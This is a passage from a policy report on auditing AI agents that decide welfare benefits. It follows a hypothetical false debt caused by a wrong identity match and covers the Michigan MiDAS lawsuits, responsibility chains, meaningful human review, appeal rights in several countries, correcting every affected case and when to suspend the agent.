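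For an audit, the most useful distinction is between what the agent wrote in its reasoning and how it treated claimants. A suspicious remark in the reasoning that changes nothing for the claimant is a lead to investigate. A letter, a delay or a suspended payment burdens the claimant even if the award turns out to be right, so the auditor should report differences between groups in these burdens as well as in outcomes. The agency should then have to show that the additional requests to group B made its awards more accurate, and that it couldn't have obtained the same information without asking.

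## Deciding who is responsible and correcting every affected case

An auditor may establish that Ana Novak's false debt began at step 2, when a search by reference number timed out and the agent picked her by name. The agency then knows what to fix, but not who is responsible for the debt. The search function may come from a supplier and the model from an AI company, but only the agency has the legal power to take Ana's money. She should therefore be able to get it back from the agency without first proving which component failed. The agency can then dispute the cost with its suppliers.

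### Tracing the responsibility chain

The responsibility chain consists of the people, organisations and components that authorised or carried out an action. The chain includes components because they help explain what went wrong, but only people and organisations can be held responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

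| Link | Its part in Ana's case | When it should answer for the debt | Evidence to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Put the agent to work and holds the power to open debts | Always, to Ana | Approved instructions, test results, impact assessment |
| System supplier | Built the register search and the loop around the model | If the system accepted a match by name against the agreed specification | Contract, version history, records of earlier timeouts |
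| Model developer | Trained the language model | If it changed the model without the notice it had promised, or misdescribed its limits | Version notices, published test results |
| Data provider | Sent the alert or kept the register | If the alert or the register entry was wrong | The original alert, the register's own history |
| Approving official | Approved the debt | Only for mistakes they could have seen and changed | What the screen showed, time available, staff instructions |

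Several parties may have failed at once. If the supplier let the agent fall back on matching names and the agency never tested what happened after a timeout, both helped cause the debt. Before launch, the contract should specify who must keep the logs, report changes to the model, help find affected cases and pay for the repair.

A supplier or agency might say that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Blycha and colleagues answer that in negligence law the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. An agency that knows agents sometimes mistake one person for another could hardly excuse itself by saying it hadn't foreseen that these two names would be confused. But courts may apply different rules to benefit decisions, so the argument may not apply to them.

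### How the courts dealt with MiDAS

People accused of fraud through Michigan's MiDAS system sued the state in one case and its contractors and officials in another. Grant Bauserman, the named plaintiff in the first case, had collected unemployment benefits until March 2014. That December, the state unemployment agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website. The hearing office sent his protest back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 anyway. The agency declared its decisions void on 30 September 2015, three weeks after he sued, and later returned the money.

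In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can sue the state for damages when it violates the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The state argued that the unemployment law already gave people other remedies, but the court found that neither exception applied. The state can also be liable for the people who act on its behalf, whether or not they were following a policy. Two of the dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create this right to damages.

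The court decided only that the case could go ahead, and the state settled for $20 million three months later. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people would share the money, which is less than $6,700 each on average. The fraud cases from that period involved nearly 50,000 people, though not all the accusations were false. Time limits probably explain part of the difference between the two groups' sizes. Under an earlier ruling, people had to sue within six months of losing their money, which excluded one of the three original plaintiffs.

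The second case, *Cahoo*, began in federal court in 2017 against three contractors and nineteen agency staff. Two of the contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, argued that, as private companies, they could not violate anyone's constitutional rights. The judge rejected this argument in 2022 because their work was so closely entwined with the state's, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* explains. FAST had agreed to design and configure the software, train staff and prepare templates for letters. Both companies' employees used state email addresses and had a state manager as an informal supervisor. But the agency had decided to treat silence as fraud before FAST arrived, and witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's staff had helped word the questionnaires. A record of who drafted and approved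 each questionnaire could have settled that disagreement.

The officials fared better. In June 2023 a federal appeals court granted the last two supervisors qualified immunity, which protects US officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. The opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (published on FindLaw), concerned only four plaintiffs because the trial judge had refused a class action. MiDAS had sent each of them questionnaires and notices, with a chance to appeal, months or years before the state took any money. The appeals court found no earlier case that clearly made this process unlawful, and it did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

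The plaintiffs dropped the case against the contractors in January 2024 after a settlement (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). The state paid, the two supervisors did not have to, and the case ended without a trial on what the contractors owed. In January 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court agreed to consider, in *Reeves v County of Wayne* (2026), whether people can also claim this kind of damages from local governments and individual employees. The court may have ruled since, so it is worth checking before relying on *Bauserman*.

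### What makes a human approval count

Staff had taken part in many of the false MiDAS fraud findings. An official's approval protects the citizen only if the official could have found the mistake and acted on it. In Ana's case, the official would need to see the original alert, both register entries and the failed search, and to know that nobody had written to her. They would also need the power to change the match, ask for documents, and refuse or pause the debt. An official who can only press "approve" or "reject" on a summary of the file can't do most of this.

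*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct a system's output, why, and how long they take, and reading some of the cases. The rates alone are ambiguous, because an official who approves everything may be working with an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. The planted mistakes that the agency used in the first weeks can help tell which.

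Some of the best evidence on rushed review comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where legal staff spend about four minutes checking each request for a default judgment. Debt collectors can make these requests when the person they sue doesn't respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 requests that the court had granted. Of these, 4% had defects serious enough for refusal, 10% should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32% contained errors that the collector should have corrected before the court granted them. The audit didn't include refused requests, so it can't show what share of bad requests the staff caught. These cases are still a close parallel to benefit debts, because only 6% of the people these collectors sue respond.

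The researchers also built an AI assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the relevant passage in the original documents. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The students had more time than court staff do, so the gains in a real court could be larger or smaller.

A clearer display doesn't always help people catch an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of how users check an agent's work. In one task in the first study, users had to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The third study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People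 found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. These are very small studies of everyday tasks, but Ana's file would look reasonable in the same way. Seeing the alert next to the register entry would probably help an official more than reading a neat account of the agent's seven steps.

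Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it over time. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, and the loss of skills that officials no longer practise. They suggest deliberate pauses before important approvals, rotation between jobs and regular practice without the agent. Much of their evidence comes from programming and older kinds of automation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is either theoretical or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. An agency will therefore have to measure its own officials' performance.

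Oversight also depends on which cases reach a reviewer, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out. If the agent refers only the cases it is unsure about, nobody will review Ana's. The agency should choose which cases need approval based on what the agent is about to do to the person, however confident the agent is.

Public bodies may not be organised for this kind of work. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials. Separate units for data protection or security typically approved a project at certain stages and did little once it was running. The researchers propose continuous oversight by the departments that use the agent, with some central control, and screens that officials without technical training have helped to design. Six interviews in one country can't show how common the problem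 is, but an agent that changes its steps from case to case needs more than a one-off approval.

### Whether agencies can afford human review

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop. Rojas was talking about agency IT work, not SNAP or other benefit decisions, but a benefits manager with too few staff could make the same argument.

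There is a strong argument against having officials approve every step. At four minutes each, the 700,000 monthly steps in the example would take about 47,000 hours, or roughly 330 full-time staff at 140 hours a month. Officials could instead approve only the 10,000 or so cases a month in which the agent proposes to cut a payment or open a debt. Worledge and colleagues' research assistants took about 14 minutes to check a case carefully, and at that pace the agency would need about 17 staff. If it couldn't afford them, it could open fewer debts, since a staff shortage is a poor reason to take people's money without a proper check.

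The choice of agent also affects how much work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

AI can also help decide which cases people review, but people still have to do the reviews. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for US food assistance. It normally assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors AI flags, though nobody measured that rate. When the simulation used 60% instead, 17 jurisdictions could reach the error target with AI-selected reviews alone, and 24 could reach it by adding ordinary reviews.

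### What people need to challenge a series of steps

Ana can't dispute a match she doesn't know about. Her notice should name the employer and the pay dates, and tell her that the agency linked the wages to her by name and birth date after a search by number failed. It should then show the calculation, explain which rule applies, and tell her how to dispute the match as well as the amount. It needs to describe only the steps that could have changed the result if they had gone differently, not every database query. The agency can leave out Anna's name to protect her privacy.

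Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes five ways in which a challenge can fail:

| What goes wrong | How it might happen to Ana |
|---|---|
| She gets no explanation | The notice gives only the amount of the debt |
| She gets an explanation but no evidence | The notice blames "undeclared wages" and doesn't name the employer |
| She has evidence but nowhere to take it | The phone line can't change a match |
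| Somebody hears her case without clear standards | One officer accepts her employment record and another refuses the same document |
| She wins but nothing changes | The agency admits the error and keeps collecting |

Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes about algorithms in 19 countries. Among the disputes that had ended, people who got at least some access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people who got none succeeded in one of 11. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases people choose to bring, and one person classified all the disputes. The figures therefore don't show that access to evidence raises the chance of winning from 9% to 93%.

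Stewart proposes letting people change an input to see whether the decision changes. If Ana removed the wages, she would see that they caused her debt. The test wouldn't show that the wages belonged to someone else, so she would also need the evidence itself. If an AI agent handled the case, the agency would have to run the test several times.

She also needs to reach someone who can correct the match and stop the collection, and who didn't approve the debt. The agency shouldn't take few complaints as a sign that the procedure works. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it. It suggests also checking whether people can use the procedure, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction and whether the same problem comes back.

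### Rights in the EU, Britain, the US and Australia

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. National law can permit them, for example for benefits, but only with suitable safeguards. In a 2023 case about the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The court has not ruled on identity matches, but Ana could argue by analogy that the match at step 2 was such a decision because everything later depended on it. In 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. The Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so auditors should check the current text.

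Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, which may delay the right's practical effect.

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules allow more automated decisions, but anyone subject to a significant one must be able to learn about it, comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a hurried signature may not exempt it. People who dispute a benefit decision can usually also ask the department to reconsider it and then appeal to an independent tribunal.

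In the United States, the constitutional right to due process applies whether a person or a computer makes the decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before the state stops someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it told courts to weigh the interests of the person and the government, the risk of error, and the value of further safeguards. In *Cahoo*, the appeals court treated collecting an old overpayment differently from stopping a current benefit. An auditor therefore needs the date of every notice and deduction to establish the order of events and tell which rule applies.

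Australians can ask for an internal review of a social security decision and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old appeals tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions with significant implications for government policy or administration, whereas the old one did not publish its first-level rulings on Robodebt. From 10 December 2026, government agencies must describe in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what personal information the programs use. These descriptions will help researchers and advice charities more than Ana, because a general policy wouldn't tell her whose wages are on her file. In late 2024 the government consulted on a legal framework for automated decisions, which the Royal Commission had recommended. Auditors should check what has become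 law since.

### Repairing the whole caseload

None of these rights replaces a search by the agency for the people it has harmed. In Michigan, appeals had resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, or about 7%. When staff reviewed the other 62,784, they reversed about 44,000 findings, according to figures in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Most people in the reversed cases had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so correcting a case often meant removing the accusation and penalty but not the whole debt.

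The review also found a common fault in cases that used averaged quarterly wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, by May 2017, 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement related to these averages. The agency had stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but took two more years to finish the review. It could have searched for averaged wages first and corrected those cases together.

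Suppose reviewers in the seven-step example find wrong identity matches in 36 of 1,825 sampled cases. That is about 2%, or roughly 2,000 of the month's 100,000 cases. The agency should immediately stop cutting payments or opening debts unless the reference number confirms the match, and pause collection on existing debts that might have the same fault. It can do this before it knows the cause, and it can still pay new claims and increases.

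The next step is to define the error in terms a computer can search for, such as any case where the claimant on the file is not the person whose reference number appears in the original alert. This definition would catch wrong matches whether or not a timeout caused them. "The agent confused Ana with Anna" covers only one case, and "the agent makes matching errors" is too vague. Replays can test the suspected cause while the search goes on.

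A program then compares the numbers in all 100,000 cases, and people investigate every case in which they differ or the alert has no usable number:

| Result of the comparison | Cases | Wrong matches that people confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers differ | 2,100 | 1,900 (the other 200 alerts contain typing errors) |
| The alert has no usable number | 1,400 | 100 |
| The numbers agree | 96,500 | None in a random sample of 1,000 |
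| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 |

At 14 minutes each, the 3,500 cases in the first two rows would take about 820 hours, or six people for a month. The clean sample from the third row rules out an error rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but nearly 300 errors could remain in the other cases. The agency should repeat the search for every month since the fault began and include people who no longer receive benefits.

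Suppose 500 of the 2,000 wrong matches led to debts averaging $1,200, 900 led to payment cuts averaging $150, and 600 didn't change the claimant's award. The agency should cancel all $600,000 of the debts and refund whatever it has collected, say $100,000. It also owes $135,000 for the cuts. It should pay the total of $235,000 without waiting for anyone to appeal or apply. If it waited and only 7% of the 1,400 people who lost money appealed, about 1,300 would get no correction.

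Each person should get a letter that explains the mistake and how to claim for further losses, such as a late-rent fee. The agency also has to tell anyone it passed the false debt to, such as a debt collector, that the debt was an error, and delete the debt from any data it uses to train risk models. Otherwise Ana could face a new investigation because of a debt she never owed.

Each wrong match may also involve a second person like Anna, whose wages the agency overlooked. The agency shouldn't open 2,000 new debts automatically. It has to write to these people first and consider their replies, and the law may limit how much it can recover after its own mistake.

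Finally, reviewers who didn't make the corrections should check a fresh random sample of them. If 6 of 300 are wrong, about 40 of the 2,000 probably are, and the agency should look for what the wrong ones have in common. The agency also needs to test the repaired agent on new cases. If the agent still matched 0.1% of alerts to the wrong person, a random sample of 300 cases would have only a 26% chance of including a wrong match, so the agency should also keep comparing the numbers in every case.

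### When to suspend the agent

Before launch, the agency should write down the conditions for suspending the agent and give a named official outside the project team the power to suspend it. Blycha and colleagues argue that no responsible official could authorise an agent without a way to limit and withdraw its authority. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, an agency that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's rights will have to suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities.

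| What the agency finds | What it should suspend |
|---|---|
| The agent has opened a debt or cut a payment without a required notice or human decision | That action in every case, immediately |
| A common fault exists and the agency can't yet identify the affected cases | Every harmful action that the fault could influence |
| The logs lack the evidence to reconstruct new decisions | All cuts, debts and refusals until logging works again |
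| Officials can't review cases before the action takes effect | The unreviewed actions, while payments continue |
| A fresh sample shows more errors in cuts and debts than staff make | Cuts and debts by the agent |
| The supplier has changed the model and nobody has rerun the tests | The new version; go back to the old one if possible |
| Faults keep appearing at different steps | The whole agent |

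Stopping everything can hurt people too, because someone with no income may be waiting for a first payment. The agency therefore needs enough trained staff to take over urgent cases, and should practise the handover. It should restart a suspended action only after it has fixed the cause, corrected the affected cases it can find and checked a fresh sample. The official who must approve the restart should be free to refuse, even if the backlog is growing.
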